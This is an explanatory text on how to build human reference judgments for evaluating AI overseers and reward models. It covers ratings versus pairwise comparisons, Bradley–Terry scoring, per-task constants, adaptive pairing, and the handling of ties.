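In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets Combining Crowdworkers and Comparative Judgement*, Henkel and Hills (2023) report that comparison had a large advantage when crowdworkers judged students' answers to reading questions. About 40 crowdworkers either marked single answers right or wrong or picked the more correct of two. Alpha was 0.66 for marking and 0.80 for comparing, and accuracy was 73% for marking and 86% for comparing. However, every pair contained one right and one wrong answer, which made comparing easier.

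The simple model gives an idea of how much easier. Let $d$ be the average gap between right and wrong answers as the crowdworkers perceive them, measured in standard deviations of their noise. If they accept an answer when it falls on the better side of the midpoint, their accuracy is $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 73% then means that $d$ is about 1.23. When they compare a right answer with a wrong one, the whole gap counts, but so does the noise from both answers, and accuracy becomes

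$$\Phi(d/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.81.$$

So the crowdworkers would have reached 81% without reading more carefully. The way the researchers built the pairs can explain about 8 of the 13 points gained. An expert who checks AI outputs can't assume that exactly one of two answers is right.

In a second experiment, about 250 crowdworkers listened to recordings of children reading aloud and judged how expressive and natural they sounded. Alpha was 0.70 for sorting single recordings into two categories and 0.78 for comparing recordings. Different people did each task, and Henkel and Hills did not assign them fully at random. The eight people in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* also agreed more when comparing, but they rated one set of captions and compared another, so the captions may explain the difference.

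### How often the formats pick different winners

Two formats can be equally reliable and still favour different outputs. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), crowdworkers judged 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. Thirteen rated the answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them, with the option of a tie. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format, converted the ratings into preferences and checked how often the two formats produced the same result.

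Absolute ratings and pairwise preferences reportedly disagreed on 58% of the pairs. The table for the human judgments gives 59.4%, so the 58% seems to be for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which judged a larger set. In most of the disagreements, the two formats did not favor opposite outputs.

| Result | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, comparisons picked a winner | 27.5% |
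| Ratings picked a winner, comparisons tied | 17.5% |
| The formats picked opposite winners | 14.2% |

The verdicts in the two formats matched on 40.6% of all pairs, which is poor agreement given that unrelated verdicts would have matched on about 33%. Where both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer in 66% of cases, still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

People who used the same format hardly agreed any better, though. Bansal and colleagues also checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and the comparisons agreed 63% of the time. Much of the 59% may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people rather than an effect of the format. Verdicts that combine three people should be steadier than one person's, so this doesn't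 rule out some effect of the format.

A further test supports the same conclusion. A second group rated both answers in each pair together, using the same scale as the original raters, and their ratings led to a different verdict on 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers at once. That may be true, but to show it they would need to know how often two groups disagree when they do exactly the same task.

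The paper is also inconsistent about which qualities matter. According to its abstract, people rate dense answers higher but prefer accurate ones when comparing. In an example in the body of the paper, however, the people who compared answers preferred the denser one, and those who rated it marked it down for being dense.

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format affects how AI systems rank. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged these picks, along with random Alpaca answers, against answers by an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers, the random answers won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead,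 the ratings-trained model's picks gained 5.0 points over random answers, and the comparison-trained model's picks gained 4.3.

Each format favoured the reward model trained on the same format. With 553 instructions, the gap between two such win rates has a standard error of up to about three points, so the 5.9-point lead under comparison is probably real, but the 0.7-point lead under ratings could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a similar pattern when it judged the answers.

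A reward model is a kind of overseer, so this affects the choice of reference. An overseer trained on preferences may score higher against a reference made of preferences, and part of its lead can disappear when experts rate the same outputs instead. Researchers comparing overseers trained in different ways should check whether the ranking is the same under both formats.

### Where each format does better

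In most of these studies, people agreed more when they compared outputs than when they rated them, but professional translators agreed hardly any more, and crowdworkers judging repetition agreed less. The common claim that comparisons are more reliable is therefore too general, and the format matters less than the conditions in which people use it.

Comparisons help most when experts use the scale differently and researchers can't correct for it. If every expert grades a similar mix of outputs, standardizing each expert's ratings gives much of the same benefit. Otherwise, comparisons within each task are safer. Neither standardized ratings nor comparisons show which outputs are good enough to use. Wolfert and colleagues make this point about comparisons.

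When many outputs are nearly equal, the better format depends on why they are so close. If most are free of the fault in question, as with repetition, experts have nothing to compare, and ratings are more reliable than a forced ranking. If the outputs differ in ways too fine for a five-point scale to show, as some of the paintings probably did, comparisons can pick up those differences. Researchers can find out which case they have by collecting a small batch of ratings first. Mostly top grades could mean either, so they should also ask the experts whether they see any difference between those outputs.

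The choice between ratings and preferences hardly matters for ranking AI systems once there are enough judgments, as the split-half results for summaries show. One person's judgment was a weak reference for scoring single outputs in nearly all of these studies, in either format. Choosing and training the raters may improve that reference more than changing the format.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found much higher agreement on ratings. They had crowdworkers rate six summaries of the same text from 1 to 5 on four qualities and also rank them overall. Alpha for coherence ratings was between 0.72 and 0.76 across five datasets, compared with 0.22 for Steen and Markert's crowdworkers. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test of agreement with experts, and the researchers reminded people of the guidelines whenever alpha fell below 0.70. They also excluded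 people who often disagreed with the rest, which raises alpha even if nobody's judgment improves. The two studies also used different summaries. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues measured agreement only for the ratings, so their study can't show whether ranking would have produced higher agreement.

The results also show that an overall ranking can hide differences in specific qualities. People usually ranked the human-written summary above the AI-written ones, but they rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher for coherence. An overseer that judges only coherence could therefore judge it correctly and still disagree with the overall ranking.

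The effort comparisons require depends mainly on how many outputs there are for each task. With two videos, the crowdworkers recruited by Wolfert and colleagues needed 25 seconds to compare them and 31 to rate both, perhaps partly because they could play both videos at once when comparing. Ranking five summaries together also took less work than rating each one. With 50 paintings, dense comparisons took about fifteen times as long as ratings. An expert judging two long reports has to read both in either format, and reading takes most of the time, so she can choose the better one and rate both in little more time than it takes to do only one of these.

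## Turning comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model

Experts who compare outputs produce a list of verdicts, such as "A beats B" and "C beats A". The Bradley–Terry model turns this list into one score per output, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often experts will prefer one output to the other. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. If output $i$ has the score $s_i$ and output $j$ the score $s_j$, then

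$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 means winning 73% of comparisons, a lead of 2 means 88%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. The difference $s_i - s_j$ equals the log-odds that output $i$ wins, which is the logarithm of the ratio between its chance of winning and its chance of losing.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model, the law of comparative judgment, in 1927. In his model, the judge's impression of each output varies randomly around a true value, and the judge picks the output that makes the stronger impression. The win rates for Hana, the strict expert, and Leo, the lenient one, came from this model with normally distributed noise. Bradley and Terry's formula uses the logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape as the cumulative normal curve and makes the algebra easier.

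### Fitting the scores

Researchers know the verdicts and have to work out the scores. They choose the scores that make the observed verdicts as probable as possible, which means maximizing the likelihood

$$L = \prod_{i<j} p_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}} \, (1 - p_{ij})^{\,c_{ji}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the model's probability that $i$ beats $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the number of times it did. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, give the condition that the best scores satisfy. For every output $i$,

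$$\text{wins}_i = \sum_j m_{ij} \, p_{ij}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. In words, each output's actual wins must equal the wins that the model expects. A computer can start with equal scores, raise the score of every output that won more often than expected, lower the others, and repeat until the numbers match. Of two outputs that each won six of ten comparisons, the one with the stronger opponents ends up with the higher score.

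Suppose experts compare three summaries, A, B and C. A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B beats C in 7 of 10. Nobody compares A with C.

| Pair | Result | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8 to 2 | 4 | 1.39 |
| B against C | 7 to 3 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| A against C (predicted) | none | 9.33 | 2.23 |

The log-odds add up to 2.23 before rounding. If we give C a score of 0, B gets 0.85 and A gets 2.23, so A should beat C about 90% of the time. This estimate is rough because each pair has only ten comparisons, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 99%.

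Suppose the experts now compare A with C, and A wins 9 of 10 comparisons. The model predicted almost exactly this, so adding the new verdicts changes the fitted probabilities by less than one percentage point. If A wins only 5 of 10, no set of scores can match all the observed win rates exactly, so the fitted probabilities are a compromise between them.

| Verdict | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
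| A beats B | 80% | 63% |
| B beats C | 70% | 53% |
| A beats C | 50% | 67% |

The fitted scores give each summary the right total of wins (13, 9 and 8), but they miss the result of every pair by about 17 percentage points. With so few comparisons, this might be chance, since a misfit this large would occur about 6% of the time even if the model were true. If experts made 100 comparisons of each pair and got the same percentages, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. One score per summary would then be too simple, perhaps because the experts judge some pairs on accuracy and others on coverage. Preferences can also run in a circle, which no set of scores can reproduce. The basic model doesn't allow ties, though extensions do.

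### A free constant for every task

The scores have no natural zero. If we add the same constant $k$ to all of them, every difference stays the same:

$$(s_i + k) - (s_j + k) = s_i - s_j$$

The Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix the zero by convention. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets one chatbot's score to 0, while *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes all the scores add up to 0.

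One convention is enough if the comparisons link all the outputs. But experts who provide a reference for overseers usually compare outputs only within a task. For two tasks, the likelihood is then a product of two parts, one containing only score differences from task 1 and the other only score differences from task 2. We can add $k_1$ to every score in task 1 and $k_2$ to every score in task 2 without changing either part. The difference between output A from task 1 and output D from task 2 becomes

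$$(s_A + k_1) - (s_D + k_2) = s_A - s_D + (k_1 - k_2)$$

Since $k_1$ and $k_2$ are arbitrary, this difference can be any number, and the verdicts contain nothing that would favour one value over another.

In the example with overseers X and Y, experts rated the outputs of task 1 at 6, 5 and 3 and those of task 2 at 3, 2 and 1. Suppose they also compared neighbouring outputs within each task, and in both tasks the best output beat the second 8 to 2 and the second beat the third 7 to 3. Both tasks would get the scores 2.23, 0.85 and 0. A and D would have the same score, although the experts rated A twice as high. More comparisons within each task wouldn't reveal this difference.

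This also affects overseers trained on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model by maximizing the Bradley–Terry likelihood on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and many developers do the same. Such a model gives every answer a score, but none of its training comparisons directly show whether an answer scoring 3 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 2 on another. *Poolwise* (2026), which tests reward models on choosing outputs across prompts, subtracted a separate constant from the scores for each of 378 prompts and confirmed that the order within every prompt stayed the same.

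Comparisons between tasks would remove the extra constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the model allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. It argues that such answers tend to differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt, which should make the verdicts more accurate. This works only if experts can compare answers to different prompts about as well as answers to the same prompt, which is plausible only if the tasks are similar.

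### Links between outputs and perfect records

The same problem can occur within one task. If experts compare A with B and C with D but never compare across these pairs, each pair has its own constant. The comparisons must be connected, meaning that a chain of them links any two outputs.

Even connected comparisons don't guarantee finite scores. Suppose A beats B in all ten comparisons. If the model gives A a probability $p$ of beating B each time, the likelihood of this result is $p^{10}$, which is 0.35 if $p$ is 0.9, 0.90 if $p$ is 0.99, and 0.99 if $p$ is 0.999. A larger gap between their scores always fits better, so no finite gap is best. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that an item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score.

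The mathematician Lester Ford worked out the exact condition for finite scores in 1957. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) states that, however the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the same condition as a network of arrows from winners to losers, in which following the arrows can lead from any item to any other. The condition can fail even when no item has won or lost all its comparisons. For example, if two good summaries each beat the other sometimes, and two bad ones do the same, but the good ones always beat the bad ones, the gap between the two pairs is infinite.

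Perfect records are common when each output appears in only a few comparisons. An output with an 80% chance of winning each comparison will win its first five about a third of the time. Researchers usually handle perfect records by adding a penalty that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. According to Hamilton and Tawn, the most common penalty in educational research treats 10 wins out of 10 as 9.7. If A and B have been compared only with each other, the gap between them becomes 3.5 instead of infinity. Using 9.9 instead would make the gap 4.6, so its size depends on a software setting. Hamilton and Tawn complain that studies in this field are often unclear about which penalty they used, if any.

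Another penalty adds an imaginary output of average quality and gives every real output, for example, a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against it. This keeps all the scores finite, but it also links tasks that experts never compared. The fit positions each task so that its outputs beat the imaginary one half the time on average, whether they are all excellent or all useless. Because the software reports scores for every task on what looks like a single scale, researchers who don't know this could easily mistake an assumption in the software for a finding about the tasks.

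### Scores for outputs and scores for systems

Chatbot Arena gives each chatbot, rather than each answer, a score for how it does across all the questions that visitors ask. There is no separate free constant for each task, because the same chatbots answer thousands of different prompts and the votes on all of them go into one set of scores. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 8,000 votes per chatbot, far more than anyone could collect for a single answer.

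Most overseer tests check verdicts on single outputs, so researchers need a score for each output rather than for each system. Suppose chatbot 1 beats chatbot 2 in 70% of comparisons. If researchers applied the system scores to single answers, chatbot 1's answer would count as better on every prompt, and an overseer would lose points for agreeing with the experts on the other 30%. An overseer that recognized chatbot 1's writing style and always chose it would get a perfect score without assessing any answers. System scores are suitable when the overseer's job is to rank systems, as in Feng and colleagues' comparison of clinical AI tools.

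*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used scores for single texts as a reference for AI judges. One dataset has 935 political advertisements and 9,489 human comparisons of which advertisement was more negative towards opponents. Because the question was the same for every pair, people could compare any two advertisements, and the scores for the whole set share a single free constant. The links between advertisements are also robust, since 18 advertisements would have to be removed before the rest split into groups with no comparisons between them.

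AI judges that graded these texts directly from 1 to 9 used the scale very unevenly. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. The judges' comparisons, also converted into scores, matched the human reference better than these grades did. Averaging all nine possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, produced an even closer match. An overseer can therefore do well against a reference made from comparisons without making comparisons itself.

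### How many comparisons are needed

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalyzed 101 sets of human comparisons, most of them from education research. They measured reliability mainly with

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

where $SD$ is the standard deviation of the fitted scores and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. The result estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the items. They recommend aiming for at least 0.8.

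Their guideline is that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Because each comparison involves two items, this could mean 500 comparisons for 100 outputs, with each output appearing ten times, or 1,000 comparisons, with each appearing twenty times. The reliability predicted from their data is similar either way, at about 0.83 for ten appearances and 0.85 for twenty. But the number of appearances explains only 28% of the variation in reliability between datasets, so a small pilot is a better guide than any general rule. A simulation study, *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022), recommends 41 comparisons per item but notes that the figure depends partly on how many items there are and how much they differ.

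If each task has four outputs and each output should appear in ten comparisons, experts must make 20 comparisons per task, or 2,000 for 100 tasks. The professionals in *GDPval* took over an hour per comparison, and at that pace the work would take more than 2,000 hours.

Experts don't have to judge every possible pair. Zhao and colleagues gave their art experts 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs of paintings. In this set, any two paintings were either compared directly or both compared with the same third painting. To check whether half the pairs were enough, the researchers had an AI model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judge all 1,225 and scored the paintings with the Elo method. They then repeated the scoring on random subsets of the pairs. The ranking from 612 pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from all 1,225.

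Some of that correlation is automatic because the 1,225 verdicts include the 612. Even if every verdict were a coin flip, wins in the half set and the full set would have a correlation of about 0.71. The observed value is much higher, so half the pairs preserved most of this model's ranking. However, the check used no expert verdicts. If expert verdicts conflict more often than the model's, either within one expert or between experts, an equally stable ranking would need more comparisons.

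### Why adaptive pairing can inflate reliability

Comparing an excellent output with a useless one adds little information because the verdict is predictable. The information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one of the outputs wins. This product is 0.25 when both outputs are equally likely to win and only 0.09 when one has a 90% chance. Adaptive pairing saves effort by using the results so far to match outputs of similar strength.

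*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes how a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed the method for school assessment. In a 2009 trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design portfolios, fewer than 6% of the possible pairs. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and an average error of about 0.67, which gave a reliability of 0.95.

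Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, doubted such figures. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 even from random data.

For example, suppose all outputs are equally good and every verdict is a coin flip. Some outputs win their first few comparisons by luck. Adaptive pairing then matches them with other lucky winners, so the model counts their next wins as victories over strong opponents. An output that wins 12 of 20 comparisons against average opponents gets a score of 0.41. If luck has also raised its opponents' estimated scores to 0.5, it gets 0.91. Low-scoring outputs would beat it half the time, but adaptive pairing rarely matches them with it.

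With adaptive pairing, luck thus pushes the scores further apart, and the extra spread is treated as real differences in the reliability formula. Suppose all the outputs are equally good. After 20 comparisons, each score has a standard error of about 0.45. With random pairing, the standard deviation of the scores would also be about 0.45, so the reliability would be close to 0. If adaptive pairing raised the standard deviation to 1, the formula would give $(1 - 0.45^2)/1$, or about 0.8, even though the outputs don't differ in quality.

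Real assessments also show signs of inflated reliability. Kimbell describes a study in which two teams separately judged the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. Two studies of mathematics work using the same software found higher correlations between teams, at 0.86 and 0.87. In Kinnear and colleagues' datasets with fewer than 52 appearances per item, reliability averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it.

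An inflated reliability estimate can make an overseer look worse than it is. If two equally reliable teams make independent errors and their scores correlate at 0.64, a perfect overseer would correlate with one team's scores at about $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.80$. Researchers who believed the reported 0.95 would expect a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.97$ and blame the overseer for the difference.

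The software's developers responded by pairing portfolios with less similar scores. The original version had aimed for pairs in which the stronger portfolio was expected to win about two times in three. They recommended at least 15 rounds of judging with a score gap of 1.5 or more, which means the stronger portfolio is expected to win at least 82% of the time. Bramley agreed that this should remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since random pairs give a trustworthy result with a few more rounds.

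The choice of penalty also matters. In simulations by Hamilton and Tawn, the common penalty that turns 10 wins into 9.7 did little to reduce the exaggerated scores from adaptive pairing. A penalty that adds a small fraction of a win and a loss between every pair of outputs worked much better, because it partly makes up for the pairs of outputs with very different scores that adaptive pairing leaves out. But most overseer tests don't need adaptive pairing. Four outputs for one task make only six pairs, and experts can judge all of them. For larger sets, the safest check is to split the experts into two groups from the start, choose pairs separately for each group, and correlate the two sets of scores.

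### Fitted scores or raw votes

Once researchers have fitted scores, they can check an overseer's choices against the order of the scores instead of each expert's vote, which removes much of the noise. Suppose experts prefer summary A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 90%. An overseer that always picks the better summary will agree with single votes 80% of the time on average, but with the correct order every time. Researchers can also calculate from the fitted probabilities that 80% is the highest expected agreement with single votes, which they could not establish from the agreement rate in *GDPval* alone. They can even use the scores to rank two summaries that no expert compared directly, provided that a chain of other comparisons links them.

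However, any error in the model becomes an error in the reference. In the example where A and C split their ten comparisons evenly, the fitted scores favour A. An overseer that picks C would be marked wrong, although the experts who compared A and C had no preference as a group. Fitted scores also don't show why experts split evenly. If half the experts prefer a thorough report and the other half prefer one with better citations, the two reports get equal scores, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

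The scores provide fewer independent tests than they seem to, since one output with too high a score can affect every pair that includes it. The usual fitting method also treats the comparisons as independent, as Licht and colleagues note. This makes the standard errors too small when the preferences come from full rankings.

A good compromise is to fit the scores to some experts' votes, then test both the overseer and the fitted scores on the other experts' votes. If the overseer predicts those votes better, it probably detects something about the outputs that the scores don't capture, and grading it against their ranking would be unfair.

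Some extensions of the model estimate how reliable each judge is. The Crowd-BT model, published in 2013, gives judge $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$ and assumes

$$P(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \eta_k \, p_{ij} + (1 - \eta_k)(1 - p_{ij})$$

If $p_{ij}$ is 0.8, a judge with a reliability of 1 prefers $i$ 80% of the time, one with 0.9 does so 74% of the time, and one with 0.5 does so 50% of the time. Fitting the model estimates these reliabilities together with the scores, so careless judges' votes count for less. This is useful with large crowds, where some people click at random.

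Weighting experts by their estimated reliability is riskier with a small panel, because the model estimates reliability only from how well an expert's votes fit with everyone else's. Suppose a single pharmacist on the panel notices that one author's drug summaries keep overstating the dose tenfold, and votes against them every time. The model would give her a low reliability estimate and reduce the weight of her votes. Researchers should ask an expert for her reasons before discounting her votes.

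## Ties and circular preferences

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every comparison has a winner and that all the verdicts reflect a single ranking of the outputs. Experts break the first assumption when they declare a tie, and the second when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Researchers must decide how to treat such verdicts before they score an overseer, and their decision can change which overseer scores highest.

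### What a tie can mean

An expert may call two summaries a tie because both are excellent or because both are useless. She may also see large differences that balance out, for example if one explains the side effects better and the other explains the dose better. Or she may suspect that one is better but be unable to tell which.

A plain "tie" in the data doesn't show why the expert preferred neither summary, and the reason matters when an overseer picks A. If both summaries are excellent, the choice does no harm. If both are useless, the overseer should have rejected them. If their strengths balance out, another expert might well prefer A too. If the expert couldn't tell which was better, the overseer may have noticed something she missed.

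Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe two kinds of indecision. A person adds up everything that favours option A and, separately, everything that favours option B. She is indifferent if both totals are small, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. She is in conflict if both are large and about equal, as when choosing between her mother and 1,000 strangers. A forced choice hides both states, because the answer looks like a firm preference. In 20 interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, 18 people showed signs of indecision in at least one of three comparisons.

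Flanigan and Si simulated how forcing undecided people to choose affects an algorithm that learns their priorities from their choices. In one setting, after 100 questions, the error in the estimated priorities was 0.16 with forced choices and 0.014 when people could report indecision, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Discarding the undecided answers was worst, with an error of 0.34. Having people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference. The simulated people always reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise, whereas a tired expert might use a tie option to avoid hard cases.

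Forced choices also make an overseer's score harder to interpret. When experts have no preference and choose at random, the highest score an overseer can expect falls, as in the *GDPval* calculation. If they instead pick the longer output, an overseer that favours length scores higher without being a better judge.

### Two models with ties

Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) each extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for both extensions, which are easiest to write using the score difference between outputs $i$ and $j$, $d = s_i - s_j$.

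Rao and Kupper assume that a judge perceives a noisy difference between two outputs and declares a tie if it is too small to notice. This gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \kappa e^{-d}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + \kappa e^{-d}} - \frac{1}{1 + \kappa e^{d}}$$

where $\ln \kappa$ is the smallest difference the judge can notice. If $\kappa$ is 1, there are no ties.

Davidson makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

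$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

If two outputs have equal scores and the tie parameter $\nu$ is 1, the three terms in the denominator are equal, so the outputs tie one time in three. Rao and Kupper's model gives the same result when $\kappa$ is 2, but the two models give different probabilities when the scores are unequal.

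| Lead in score | Model | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | Rao–Kupper, $\kappa = 2$ | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| 2 | Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 67% | 24% | 9% |

In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses is $e^d$ whatever the value of $\nu$. With a lead of 2, it is about 7.4 to 1, as in the basic Bradley–Terry model, so ties change how often there is a winner but not the odds of who wins. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that Rao and Kupper's model lacks this property. In the table, its ratio for the same lead is about 12 to 1. Because the same lead implies different ratios in the two models, researchers should say which one they used.

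Many projects skip these models and count a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose A beats B four times, loses twice and ties four times. Counting half-wins gives A six wins out of ten and a lead of $\ln(6/4)$, or 0.41. Davidson's model gives a lead of $\ln(4/2)$, or 0.69. The two methods usually produce the same order, though. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that if every pair has been compared equally often, Davidson's model gives the same ranking as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie.

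Ameli and colleagues found that neither model fitted the ties on Chatbot Arena well. The error on ties exceeded 10% because the models use the same tie parameter for every pair of chatbots. When Ameli and colleagues let the parameter vary between pairs, building it from contributions by both chatbots, the error fell about a hundredfold. Some pairs evidently tie more often than expected from the gap between their scores.

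### Whether ties mean equal quality

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that ties on such sites reflect the question more than the chatbots. They used three sets of votes with 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons, of which 30% to 40% were draws. Ties and "both bad" votes together made up 35.7% of the Arena votes described earlier, so the draws in the three sets probably include both kinds of vote.

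Four rating systems went through the votes in order and predicted each result before learning from it. When the systems did not learn from draws, their predictions improved by a relative 1% to 3%, even though they still had to predict draws. For example, the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy on votes about AI search tools rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Removing the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

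GPT-4.1 also rated the difficulty and objectivity of the questions behind 3,000 of the comparisons. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' own ratings had little effect. Draws were less likely, by 4% to 11%, only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps.

This last result is weaker evidence against the usual view of ties than it seems. In Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$, raising the lead from 0 to 1 lowers the share of ties only from 33.3% to 30.7%, a relative fall of 8%. The model therefore predicts only a weak link between ties and rating gaps unless the gaps are very large. Two chatbots with equal ratings can also give answers of very different quality to a particular question, and chatbots with different ratings can both get an easy question right. When experts compare individual outputs,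 a tie may still mean that the two outputs are equally good. Ignoring ties may be sensible for ranking chatbots, but it would discard useful verdicts from a reference for overseers.

### Giving an overseer credit for ties

An overseer that grades from 0 to 100, or with decimals, almost never gives two outputs the same grade, so preferences derived from its grades miss nearly every expert tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, studied this problem in machine translation, where programs score translations and researchers check the scores against those of professional translators. The translators' scores tied on 53% of the English–German pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. One program, Metric-X, tied on only 0.7%, so it must have disagreed with the translators on more than half of the pairs.

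Leaving out the pairs on which the experts tie doesn't solve the problem. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which experts score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so six of the 15 pairs are ties. One overseer reproduces all the ties but swaps the scores of the last two translations. Another scores the translations 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which orders the other nine pairs correctly but reproduces none of the ties. A formula used for years in an annual translation competition leaves out the experts' ties, so it gives the second overseer a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78.

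They propose a simpler measure that counts a correctly predicted tie as a success:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs tied by both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The overseer that reproduces the ties now scores 14 out of 15 (93%), and the one that never ties scores 9 out of 15 (60%).

But this measure penalises overseers with fine-grained scores even when they give equally good outputs nearly the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count a pair as a tie if its two scores differ by no more than a threshold, which they choose to give the highest accuracy. Suppose experts rate four summaries 6, 6, 5 and 5, and an overseer scores them 88, 85, 80 and 71.

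| Threshold | Pairs that count as ties | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | A and B | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | A and B, B and C | 4 of 6 |
| 8 | A and B, B and C, A and C | 3 of 6 |
| 9 | All but B and D, A and D | 4 of 6 |

At the best threshold, 3, the overseer matches the experts' tie between A and B but misses their tie between C and D, because any threshold that produces that tie also turns two real differences into ties.

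A threshold that works on one set of outputs may fail on another. Deutsch and colleagues used one year's translations to choose a threshold for one program, then applied it to another year's. For English to German, accuracy changed by about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese to English, the threshold did not generalize, probably because experts tied on 23% of pairs in one year and 41% in the other. To estimate how an overseer will do on new tasks, researchers should therefore choose the threshold on some tasks and measure accuracy on others.

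They should also report the score an overseer would get by calling every pair a tie. On the English–German data, this strategy was right 53.4% of the time, while Metric-X, the best of the programs, reached 60.5% after calibration. A single accuracy figure also combines two abilities, recognising ties and ordering the remaining pairs. COMET-22, another of the programs, was better at the first, so it would be more useful for spotting equally good translations than for picking the better of two.

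*How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) applies the method to chatbot answers that people rated from 1 to 3. With only three grades, 55.7% of the human-rated pairs were ties. GPT-4 used the same scale and tied on 52.4%, so it needed no threshold. A program that measures similarity to a reference answer tied on only 10.4%, even with a threshold. The paper uses one threshold per program for all tasks, because on a task where every human rating is the same, the best threshold would make every pair a tie.

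Ties can also keep an overseer's hardest tasks out of its score. Researchers often compute a correlation for each task and average the results, but a correlation is undefined if the overseer gives every output the same grade, so that task drops out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues found that Metric-X's average covered 1,133 source sentences, while another program's covered 773. The other program had the higher average, but when both were scored on the same 773 sentences, Metric-X was ahead, at 0.296 to 0.281.

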